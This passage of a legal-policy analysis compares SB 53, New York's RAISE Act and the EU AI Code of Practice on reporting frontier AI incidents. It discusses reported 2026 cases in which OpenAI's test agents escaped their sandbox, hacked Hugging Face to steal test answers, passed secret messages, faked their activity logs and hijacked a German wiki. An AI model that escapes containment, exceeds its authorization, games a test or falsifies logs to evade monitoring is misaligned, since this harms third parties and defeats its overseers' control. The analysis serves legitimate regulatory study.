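California's deadline in the example depends on what "discovering" means. On the broader reading, the developer discovered the incident on Monday, when it learned of the accident and had good reason to think that its model was responsible. SB 53 supports this reading because it lets a developer file an amended report if it later discovers information about the incident. The legislature evidently expected some first reports to be incomplete. Early reporting would also serve the law's purpose of informing officials promptly.

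On the narrower reading, a developer must discover "the critical safety incident" itself, and on Monday it had only evidence that one might have occurred. California's legislature could have referred to a reasonable belief, as New York's later did, but it chose a word that more naturally describes knowledge. A developer facing a penalty for late reporting could argue that a court shouldn't extend the duty to suspicions.

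Neither reading is clearly right, but in the example they give dates only three days apart, and a cautious developer would use the earlier one. The difference could be much greater for the deception clause. Suppose engineers find in January that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring, and conclude in March that this demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If discovery means learning of the behavior, the report was due in January or early February. If it means recognizing that the behavior meets the legal definition, the 15 days start in March, and the developer can affect its own deadline by deciding how quickly to investigate.

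Both state laws refer to what the "frontier developer" discovers or learns, but neither reporting section explains when an employee's knowledge becomes the company's. An engineer may, for example, notice a problem on a Saturday, tell a manager on Monday and reach the legal department on Wednesday. The National Law Review article advises staff to record when they learned the facts, who assessed the event and when they made each reporting decision. Such a record would help a company show that it reported on time, but it could also prove that the company reported late.

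New York can settle some of these questions more easily than California. DFS has general authority to make rules implementing the RAISE Act, so it could give examples of facts that establish a reasonable belief. The reporting section of SB 53 lets Cal OES make regulations only about federal rules that could serve as an alternative to reporting under the state law. As Gluck notes, California relies on recommendations to the legislature to update the law's definitions.

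### What each report must contain

New York requires its reporting form to cover the same four items as California's, including the date of the incident and whether it involved internal use of a model. These items are a minimum, so Cal OES and DFS can add others to their forms. Neither statute expressly requires a developer's report to include the victims' identities, the technical cause or the developer's efforts to prevent a recurrence.

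The Code requires much more in the first report. A signatory must give the following information, to the best of its knowledge:

- the start and end dates of the incident;
- the harm, and the victim or affected group;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- the material available on the model's involvement;
- what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
- anything it recommends that the authorities do.

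If some of this information isn't yet available, the signatory must say so in the report. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident, and signatories can redact information where other EU law requires it. A root cause analysis, which covers the inputs, the outputs and any failure of the model's safeguards, can wait until a later report. So can a description of patterns the signatory found when monitoring the model after release, which can include data on near misses.

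Under the Code, the signatory must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with all nine items within 60 days of resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. In the warehouse example, if the developer sent its first report on 26 January, the next would be due by 23 February. If it resolved the incident on 1 March, its final report would be due by 30 April. It would also have to keep its documentation for at least five years.

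By contrast, both state laws say that a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more. If a developer tells DFS after 72 hours that the cause is unknown, then finds the cause a month later, the reporting section does not expressly require an update. DFS could change this through its power to consider requirements for information after an incident. Until it does, DFS has a stronger claim than the AI Office to an early warning but a weaker claim to the full explanation.

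### Cal OES and DFS as recipients

Cal OES accepts reports through an online portal, which it links to from its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page appears under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the agency's unit for cyber threats. Large frontier developers also use the portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing.

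In New York, the office within DFS is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which was still hiring a few months before the law's start date. *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a September 2026 report by local radio station WRFA, describes Marc Gilman's appointment as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time hire, although DFS staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law. The state's homeland security and emergency services division is also helping to implement it, which could give DFS access to people who handle emergencies.

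DFS has told large frontier developers to register through its RAISE Portal by 1 January 2027. According to the National Law Review article, DFS's guidance also gives them 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to file their summaries of internal-use risk, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer can propose a different schedule, but the New York office must agree to it, which is not required in California. The article describes the statutory deadlines for incident reports and DFS's acceptance of amended reports, but it mentions no separate DFS form or additional list of contents.

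The New York State Legislature text requires large developers to name a primary, a secondary and a tertiary contact when they register, all able to receive inquiries from DFS "or other governmental entities". This could make a brief first report more useful, because officials would know whom to call with questions. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, so DFS might have only the contact details in their reports.

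In both states only the Attorney General, not the agency that receives reports, can sue over a failure to report. The New York office must consider sending incident reports to the Attorney General where appropriate, and in California Cal OES may send reports to appropriate state agencies. State lawyers may therefore see what a developer tells Cal OES or DFS. Neither state's reporting section contains an assurance, like the one in the Code, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

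### The AI Office and the Digital Omnibus

Unlike the state agencies, the AI Office is part of the institution that can fine a company for failing to report. The Code also requires signatories to report to national authorities "as applicable", so an incident involving a general-purpose model may require a second report within the EU.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* distinguishes from the duty to inform the AI Office. The provider ordinarily reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident happened. A company that developed both a general-purpose model and a high-risk hiring tool based on it could have to report the same discrimination to both the AI Office and a national authority.

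The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments to EU digital law, changes the rules so that some providers report directly to the AI Office. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have put the AI Office in charge of supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider. Such a provider would send both kinds of report to the AI Office, which would remove a possible source of confusion, though Article 55 reports already went there. If a different company built a hiring tool on someone else's model, the tool's provider and the model's provider could still report to different authorities.

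### Reports from the public

Anyone can report a suspected critical safety incident to Cal OES, and DFS will have to provide a similar channel. Officials may therefore learn of incidents that a developer misses or decides don't qualify. For example, a warehouse worker could report an accident that the developer had blamed on faulty machinery.

The agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. This discretion lets them set aside complaints about wrong answers or offensive output, which might otherwise take up much of a small office's time, but it also means the public can't insist on an investigation. Gluck suggests that developers may worry about unverified claims. Neither reporting section requires the state to tell a developer about a report or give it a chance to respond, which leaves developers in a somewhat uncertain position.

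The Code relies more on the companies. Signatories must tell users and other third parties about direct channels, "if available", for reporting incidents to the company or to the authorities. A user's message can start one of the Code's reporting periods by making the signatory aware of its model's involvement in an incident.

### Who can see the reports?

California and New York both exempt reports submitted under each law's reporting section from public records requests, whether the reports come from developers or the public. Journalists therefore can't obtain them that way.

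Both states give extra protection to reports related to internal use. Cal OES must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to personnel with "a specific need to know the information". New York's office must take "all reasonable precautions" to limit access to personnel "authorized to know". California's wording is a little stricter. Although these rules appear beside the provisions on quarterly risk summaries, they cover "any reports related to internal use", which can include an incident report. The required statement about internal use may therefore affect how many officials see the report, as well as helping the state classify the incident.

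In the EU, the Code says the AI Office will handle information from signatories under Article 78 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Besides incident reports, this protection also covers the unredacted safety framework that each signatory gives the AI Office. Officials can compare an incident with what the company said in its framework it would do.

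### Can the three bodies share reports with one another?

New York has the clearest power to share reports with California and the EU. DFS's office may send incident reports to "other governmental entities", and the RAISE Act doesn't limit this to bodies in New York or the United States. Cal OES is a governmental entity, and the AI Office probably is too, as part of the European Commission. When deciding whether to send a report, DFS's office may consider the incident's severity, continuing risks, legal obligations and the need to coordinate with others. It may also consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

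California's list of recipients is narrower. Cal OES or the state's Attorney General may send reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". That last phrase more naturally means California's own agencies than New York's, because it appears in a California statute and follows references to the legislature and the Governor. The list includes no foreign authority. SB 53 therefore gives Cal OES no clear permission to send a report to DFS or the AI Office, though another source of authority might allow it, since a public records exemption doesn't by itself prohibit sharing between governments. When California officials send reports to a listed recipient, they must "strongly consider" the risks that New York's office may consider but doesn't have to.

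Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulatory authorities outside the EU, but only if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Without such an arrangement, the AI Office could not use this provision to send a developer's confidential report to DFS or Cal OES. Either agency could in principle enter into one, although Cal OES is an emergency agency and would first have to show that it counts as a regulatory authority.

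Sharing reports would be useful mainly because the deadlines differ. If the developer in the warehouse example reports to DFS on 14 January, the New York office could send the report to Cal OES the same day, 12 days before the developer's own report to California is due. But DFS has no duty to do this. The RAISE Act's duties also apply in addition to those under other laws, so the developer would still have to report to Cal OES and the AI Office itself.

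Confidentiality is an obstacle even where the law allows sharing. A report that the New York office sends to another governmental entity remains exempt under New York's public records law, but that law doesn't bind other states. If DFS sent Cal OES a copy, California's exemption might not cover it, because that exemption protects reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53's reporting section. Other exemptions could apply, but DFS would want to settle that question before sending anything sensitive.

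*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. DFS already belongs to a network of regulators that exchange confidential information. The platform would let states send documents safely, but SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to share reports with other states, and the platform would not change that. Reports might therefore travel mainly from New York to other states.

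### What the public will learn

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send California's legislature and Governor an anonymized annual summary of incidents. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A summary of only one or two incidents would be hard to anonymize, since few companies train frontier models and journalists may already have covered the event. Cal OES might then be able to report little more than the number of incidents, and even that could suggest which company was involved.

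New York's summaries begin a year later and must cover more. Besides aggregated incident information, DFS's office must include relevant developments, any changes it recommends to the RAISE Act, and any other information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. WRFA calls this a public report. The New York State Senate's text requires the office to send it to the Governor, legislative leaders and the heads of two committees, but doesn't separately require publication.

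Both summaries cover incidents that the agency has reviewed, so they can include a report from the public only if officials choose to review it. The Code of Practice does not provide for a comparable annual summary. It requires signatories to publish shortened versions of their safety frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A serious incident could therefore lead to months of correspondence with the AI Office without any public account.

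## Did the AI break-ins of 2026 count as reportable incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Cal OES took the view that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this. That view is clearly right for three of the four kinds of critical safety incident, but much less clearly right for the fourth. OpenAI told the European Commission about the break-in before announcing it publicly, although lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it to.

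### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, left their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to attack another company.

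Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that gave more details. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

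No account mentions a death or injury, and the damage to Hugging Face seems to have been limited. *The Courtesy Regime*, which is weak evidence because it is a commentator's blog post, describes an agent that only simulated its destructive commands. The agent read a file containing 136 keys, an internal database and five customer datasets connected to the test, but did not alter the database. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether customer or partner data had been taken.

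### What Cal OES told the legislature

The California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the attack on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true, but it does not explain which condition the attack did not meet.

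"It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," said Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee. She also called it "no secret" that, when the law passed, no frontier company met its thresholds for an incident report. If qualifying events are very rare, officials who receive no reports can't tell whether companies are complying or hiding incidents.

Snow's testimony does not settle the law, because the Attorney General decides whether to sue over a missing report and a court would decide what the statute means. Snow also testified more than two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs, which matter for the deception clause.

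### The three kinds that require harm

The clause on model weights doesn't apply. Even if the agents had copied weights from Hugging Face's servers, the clause would apply only if the weights belonged to a frontier model and copying them had led to death or bodily injury.

The loss-of-control clause fits the event better, because agents that leave a test environment and attack an uninvolved company are a strong example of lost control in the ordinary sense. But the clause also requires injury, and nobody was hurt. A press release from California State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, didn't mention that requirement when it gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what developers would have to report.

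The clause on catastrophic harm requires the most interpretation. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the harm was far below the definition's thresholds, so the break-ins do not meet the clause on its stricter reading.

On the looser reading, some harm would be enough if the attack had carried a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale. It would be hard to show that this attack could foreseeably have caused a billion dollars in damage, because the agents were looking for test answers and the available account suggests that they avoided destroying anything. The keys could still support an argument that the risk existed, since an attacker who holds a hosting company's credentials might be able to reach its customers too.

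Anthropic disclosed in late July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The same clause requires the harm in a catastrophic risk to arise from "a single incident", so if such break-ins did serious damage, the developer would have to decide whether to add the three companies' losses together. The break-ins would look like a single incident if one model had entered all three networks while pursuing one task, but not if three separate tests had gone wrong in the same way.

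### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

OpenAI's duty to report depended mainly on the fourth kind of incident, because that kind requires no harm. It applies only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques."

An AI agent can break out of a test environment without deceiving anyone. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents might have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But they added that the agents may have "simply used all available means" to solve the task, and that public reports didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

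The faked logs supply some of this missing evidence. If OpenAI's staff relied on those logs to monitor the agents, then falsifying them is close to a clear example of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The evidence is weaker if the agents altered the logs only to earn a better score, because the clause requires the deception to be aimed at controls or monitoring. The secret messages are weaker evidence still, because agents can communicate through a channel their developer doesn't know about without giving the developer any false information.

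### Does SB 53 exempt safety evaluations?

SB 53 has an exception for evaluations in only one of the four clauses that define a critical safety incident. The deception clause excludes only deception in the context of "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The other three clauses have no such exception, so if a developer had lost control of an agent under test and the agent had injured someone, the developer would have had to report it. Press accounts suggest a broader exception that excludes the event because it happened during a test. KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation".

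The press reading is correct only if "this behavior" means dangerous behavior in general, or at least hacking. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, so anything the agents did to get around OpenAI's controls could then fall within the exception. A practical argument for this reading is that testers deliberately remove safeguards and push models to misbehave, and a duty to report the surprising results might discourage thorough testing. OpenAI could add that it wanted to measure how well the agents break through security controls, and that they applied this skill to the wrong controls.

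On the narrower reading, "this behavior" refers to what the clause has just described, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. OpenAI then loses the exception unless it designed the test to see whether its models would do this. Arnold and Llerena think it probably did not. They infer from ExploitGym, the benchmark involved, that the test was designed to elicit hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, and they know of nothing to suggest that its designers contemplated an attack on a real company. Even so, they say only that this condition is "arguably met".

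The narrower reading is better. Nothing earlier in the clause mentions hacking or dangerous behavior in general, so "this behavior" can refer only to the deception. The word "designed" also points to what the testers were trying to find out, and it adds little under the press reading.

A court could reasonably find that the evaluation was still the "context" for everything the agents did, even after they reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face to pass the test, and the logs they faked recorded their own activity for OpenAI. The argument that they also left that context, which would make the evaluation's purpose irrelevant, is therefore less convincing.

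If the narrower reading is correct, the exception can't support Cal OES's conclusion. OpenAI then had a duty to report if the agents deceived it in the relevant sense and the deception demonstrated enough risk.

### Did the event demonstrate a greater catastrophic risk?

Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy. The attack caused little financial harm and no injuries, so they see it as far from the mass casualties or enormous losses the statute is aimed at. They also point out that most improvements in AI capabilities increase the potential consequences of agents' actions. If any sign of greater capability were enough, the word "materially" would exclude very little.

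The opposite reading is also reasonable, because the clause depends on what the deception demonstrates rather than what it causes. An unsuccessful or harmless attack can still be good evidence of danger. Before July, a developer might have thought it unlikely that hundreds of its agents would cooperate in an unauthorized attack on a real company while falsifying their records. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own testing until days after Hugging Face had shut it down. If the false logs contributed to that delay, they showed that agents could carry out a cyberattack without their developer noticing. A similar delay during an attack on a hospital network or a payment system could cause serious harm.

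The model must also deceive its developer "in a manner that" demonstrates the increased risk, so the deception itself, and not only the hacking, has to be part of what makes the event alarming. The effect of the false logs on OpenAI's monitoring therefore matters a great deal.

Based on the facts public in July, OpenAI could reasonably have decided not to report. By the end of August, the argument for reporting was much stronger, though not certain to succeed. OpenAI had access to its own logs throughout. If it discovered a reportable incident on 21 July, its report was due by 5 August, five days before the hearing. According to Mission Local, the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, so the discovery date and the deadline could have been earlier.

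Arnold and Llerena object to how SB 53 structures the reporting duty. Officials often need detailed information to judge whether a model deceived its developer or revealed a greater risk, and incident reports are supposed to provide it. But the developer must make these judgments before officials receive anything.

### Would a report have added anything?

A report to Cal OES about the Hugging Face attack would probably have told officials little beyond what was in the news. OpenAI had published more than the four items SB 53 requires in a report before the 15-day deadline. KQED reported that a company spokesperson also told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

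Arnold and Llerena still had more detailed questions about how difficult the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. The METR and Redwood investigation answered only some of these. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. SB 53's reporting section does not give Cal OES the power to demand the remaining answers.

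*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, supports SB 53's general approach of trusting companies to manage risks while officials check their claims. But it concludes that California will need to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### What would New York's law have required?

The RAISE Act would have led to the same uncertainty if it had been in force in July, because it uses the same definition. New York's lower standard of knowledge, a reasonable belief, might have made some difference. If OpenAI had found signs of false logs but had not yet confirmed who or what altered them, it could have had a duty to report in New York but not yet in California. The lower standard helps only when the facts are uncertain. A developer that knows exactly what its agents did, and reasonably concludes that the law doesn't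 cover it, does not have a reasonable belief that a reportable incident occurred.

If the reporting period began on 21 July, a report to DFS would have been due by 24 July. OpenAI might also have argued that the unreleased model fell outside the RAISE Act's territorial limit. That argument would be much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if customers in New York were using it.

### Would SB 1047 have covered the attack?

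Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener's earlier AI safety bill, in September 2024. Wiener told Mission Local he believed it would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

The bill that the legislature passed had a broader reporting duty. It would have required developers to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours about an "artificial intelligence safety incident", meaning an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways. Two of them fit the attack well: a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Neither required deception or injury, and the definition had no exception for evaluations.

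OpenAI could have argued that it had requested hacking, but it had not requested an attack on Hugging Face, and its controls had failed in any case. It would have been harder to settle whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. For cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and for crimes that a model commits with limited human oversight, a critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Lawyers would have argued over this much as they would over SB 53's deception clause, but they could have cited the whole event as evidence of risk, not only the deception, and the financial threshold was half that of SB 53.

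Wiener's claim is therefore plausible, and stronger than the equivalent claim about SB 53, but he can't be certain, and the text of the bill doesn't show that it would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 could have led to mandatory audits and further measures against loss of control. An amended version of SB 53 also required annual third-party audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the enacted law does not. Newsom's office defended the law he signed, saying that it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

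### The California Attorney General's case

Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate OpenAI without first deciding whether the attack was a critical safety incident. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Politico report, notes that Bonta had approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before, under a binding agreement that included security commitments. Bonta also said his office was watching whether AI companies complied with state consumer protection, data security and privacy laws, among others.

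Attorney General Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes it as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena can require the company to hand over internal records that an SB 53 report would leave out, including evidence of when it learned about the agents' behavior.

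Bonta sued OpenAI in November. He claims that the company's lack of safeguards led to the attack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public. A court could accept these claims even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

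A company could violate SB 53 through the way it handled or described an incident, even if it didn't have to report it. In AGORA's copy of the text, a large frontier developer must comply with its own safety framework, which has to address the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable.

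### Was the attack a serious incident in the EU?

Whether the break-ins were reportable under Article 3(49) of the AI Act depends first on harm. Nobody was hurt, and there was no irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Hugging Face's systems apparently remained usable, so serious harm to property would be hard to establish. The best remaining argument is that the agents, if they read personal data, may have caused an infringement of EU data protection obligations, which protect fundamental rights. But the Commission's draft guidance would count only significant, large-scale interference with those rights, and five datasets connected to a hacking test don't obviously meet that standard.

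The break-ins are more clearly reportable under the wider reading of the Code of Practice. An AI model's break-in at another company is a cyberattack, and signatories such as OpenAI must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Under the narrower reading, the breach must also have caused one of the harms in Article 3(49), so the same difficulties apply.

There is a separate dispute about whether Article 55 covers models still being tested. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and that the reporting duty relates to market access. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released. If Küsters is right, OpenAI had no duty to report what that model did, however serious it was.

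*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) takes the opposite view, concluding that this event was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One argument for reportability is that if OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market, a test involving it was not simply a test of an unreleased model. Recital 115 also refers to a model's development, which suggests that the reporting duty isn't limited to what customers do with the model. But a recital can't override an exemption in the Act itself, so the argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol is safer. That argument would not apply if every agent in a future incident ran on an unreleased model.

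### What OpenAI told the AI Office

OpenAI did inform European officials. On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*), so OpenAI must have done so by 21 July. Herbosch also writes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office.

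It is less clear whether this was a formal report under Article 55. The official described a private briefing, with more information to follow, and said the Commission would consider whether to "follow up more formally". A briefing might satisfy the requirement to act without undue delay, but the Code also requires specific information and regular updates.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office then sent both companies formal requests for information. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the first requests asked providers of the most advanced models whether they ran those models in environments the models could not break out of.

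These were the AI Office's first formal requests under the Act, issued on 29 August, less than four weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the requests are legally binding, that incorrect or incomplete answers can lead to fines, and that the Office can then evaluate a model itself. The Office can therefore ask about a provider's compliance without proving that a particular event was a serious incident. The dispute over unreleased models could still limit what it may demand. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) listed the Commission's questions to the two companies among its main developments on 24 November.

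### The German wiki

OpenAI did file an incident report with the Commission about another event. For two months, its agents had taken over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another, producing about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Outside researchers had discovered the activity, and OpenAI's leadership knew about it weeks before the company confirmed it publicly on 5 September.

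The unauthorized takeover of a website is harder to classify as a serious incident than the Hugging Face attack. It might count as a cybersecurity breach under the Code, but it is debatable whether the breach was serious, and nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm. It also isn't clear which obligation OpenAI was meeting when it filed the report. OpenAI may have thought it had to report, or that reporting was safer after the Commission had started asking questions.

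Under SB 53, the wiki takeover would be reportable only if the agents had used the wiki to deceive OpenAI and this demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Mission Local concludes that the law did not cover it. Yet an early report about the wiki could have been more useful to California than one about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI announced that attack before any report to Cal OES would have been due, but the public learned about the wiki only months after the agents took it over.

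## How did California's definition reach other state laws?

New York took its definition of a critical safety incident from California's SB 53 in December 2025. Six months earlier, its legislature had passed the RAISE Act with a different definition, which closely followed SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. New York's law now combines SB 53's definition with a reporting deadline that originated in SB 1047.

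| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | California's legislature passes SB 1047, which Newsom vetoes the next month |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | The drafters of the EU's Code of Practice publish three drafts |
| 12 June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 17 June 2025 | A working group convened by Newsom publishes the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* |
| 8 July 2025 | An amended SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident |
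| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes the final Code of Practice |
| 5 September 2025 | A further amended SB 53 requires death or injury for two of the four kinds |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act after agreeing amendments that replace its text |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the final version |

### The incident clause in SB 1047

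SB 1047's 72-hour reporting period would have started when a developer learned of an incident or formed a reasonable belief that one had occurred, as the legal blog Inside Global Tech explains. In the California Legislature's text of the bill, an incident was an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- a model autonomously doing something that no user had requested;
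- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

A developer that discovered its model weights had been stolen would have had three days to tell the state, if the theft made a critical harm demonstrably more likely.

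### New York's first definition

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used the term "safety incident". According to Gluck's comparison of that version with SB 53, the term covered any known incident of critical harm, as well as four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four kinds were almost the same as those in SB 1047, which listed the ways of losing control of model weights in the same order, from theft to escape.

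New York's bill also shared SB 1047's 72-hour deadline and reasonable belief standard. Outside incident reporting, it prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Gluck notes that SB 1047 had originally included such a ban. Given so many shared features, New York's drafters very likely worked from the vetoed bill.

New York made changes, defining critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. If a person had used the model to cause the harm, it counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Reports would have gone to both the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services.

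### What the California Report recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley led the group. It published its final report five days after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act.

The report recommended "adverse event reporting", a practice used in medicine, in which a public body collects reports of harm and malfunctions after a product is in use. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users and companies further down the supply chain. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the working group's reasons in its July analysis of SB 53. The group argued that developers know much more than officials about how their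 models behave, and that combining reports from many sources would reduce that gap, help government and industry coordinate their responses, and begin to provide data on the costs and benefits of regulation.

SB 53 adopted this combination of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from the public. But the committee does not trace the wording of the four kinds of critical safety incident to the working group. The group praised reporting systems in other industries for revealing near misses and unforeseen hazards as well as actual harm, which supports a broader definition than the one California enacted.

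### How SB 53 changed between July and September

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 already included the four kinds of critical safety incident now in the law, but with fewer conditions. A developer would have had to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

| Provision | 8 July 2025 | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or changing or copying of, model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
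| Loss of control | Must cause death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property | Must cause death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Must subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Must also demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Casualties needed for a catastrophic risk | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of catastrophic harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
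| Models covered | All foundation models of a large developer | Frontier models |
| Recipient | Attorney General | Cal OES |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 15 days |

New York's bill influenced California's before the influence ran the other way. At the committee's hearing on 16 July, Senator Wiener agreed to amendments that made California's bill stricter by lowering the casualty threshold to 50 and introducing the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The committee cited New York's 72-hour deadline in questioning whether 15 days was too slow for an emergency. It also doubted that the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency, so the 24-hour report would go to a law enforcement or public safety agency.

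The July amendments also added a fifth kind of incident. A developer would have had to report the first time one of its models reached a threshold for dangerous capability or catastrophic risk in the developer's own safety protocol, even if no accident, theft or misuse had occurred. For example, if a company's protocol required extra precautions for models able to help make a biological weapon, the company would have had to tell the state when a model first reached that level. The bill no longer included this provision by 5 September.

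By then the bill was much narrower. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". The changes it lists include limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The injury requirement for stolen weights was therefore a deliberate concession.

### Whose objections shaped the definition?

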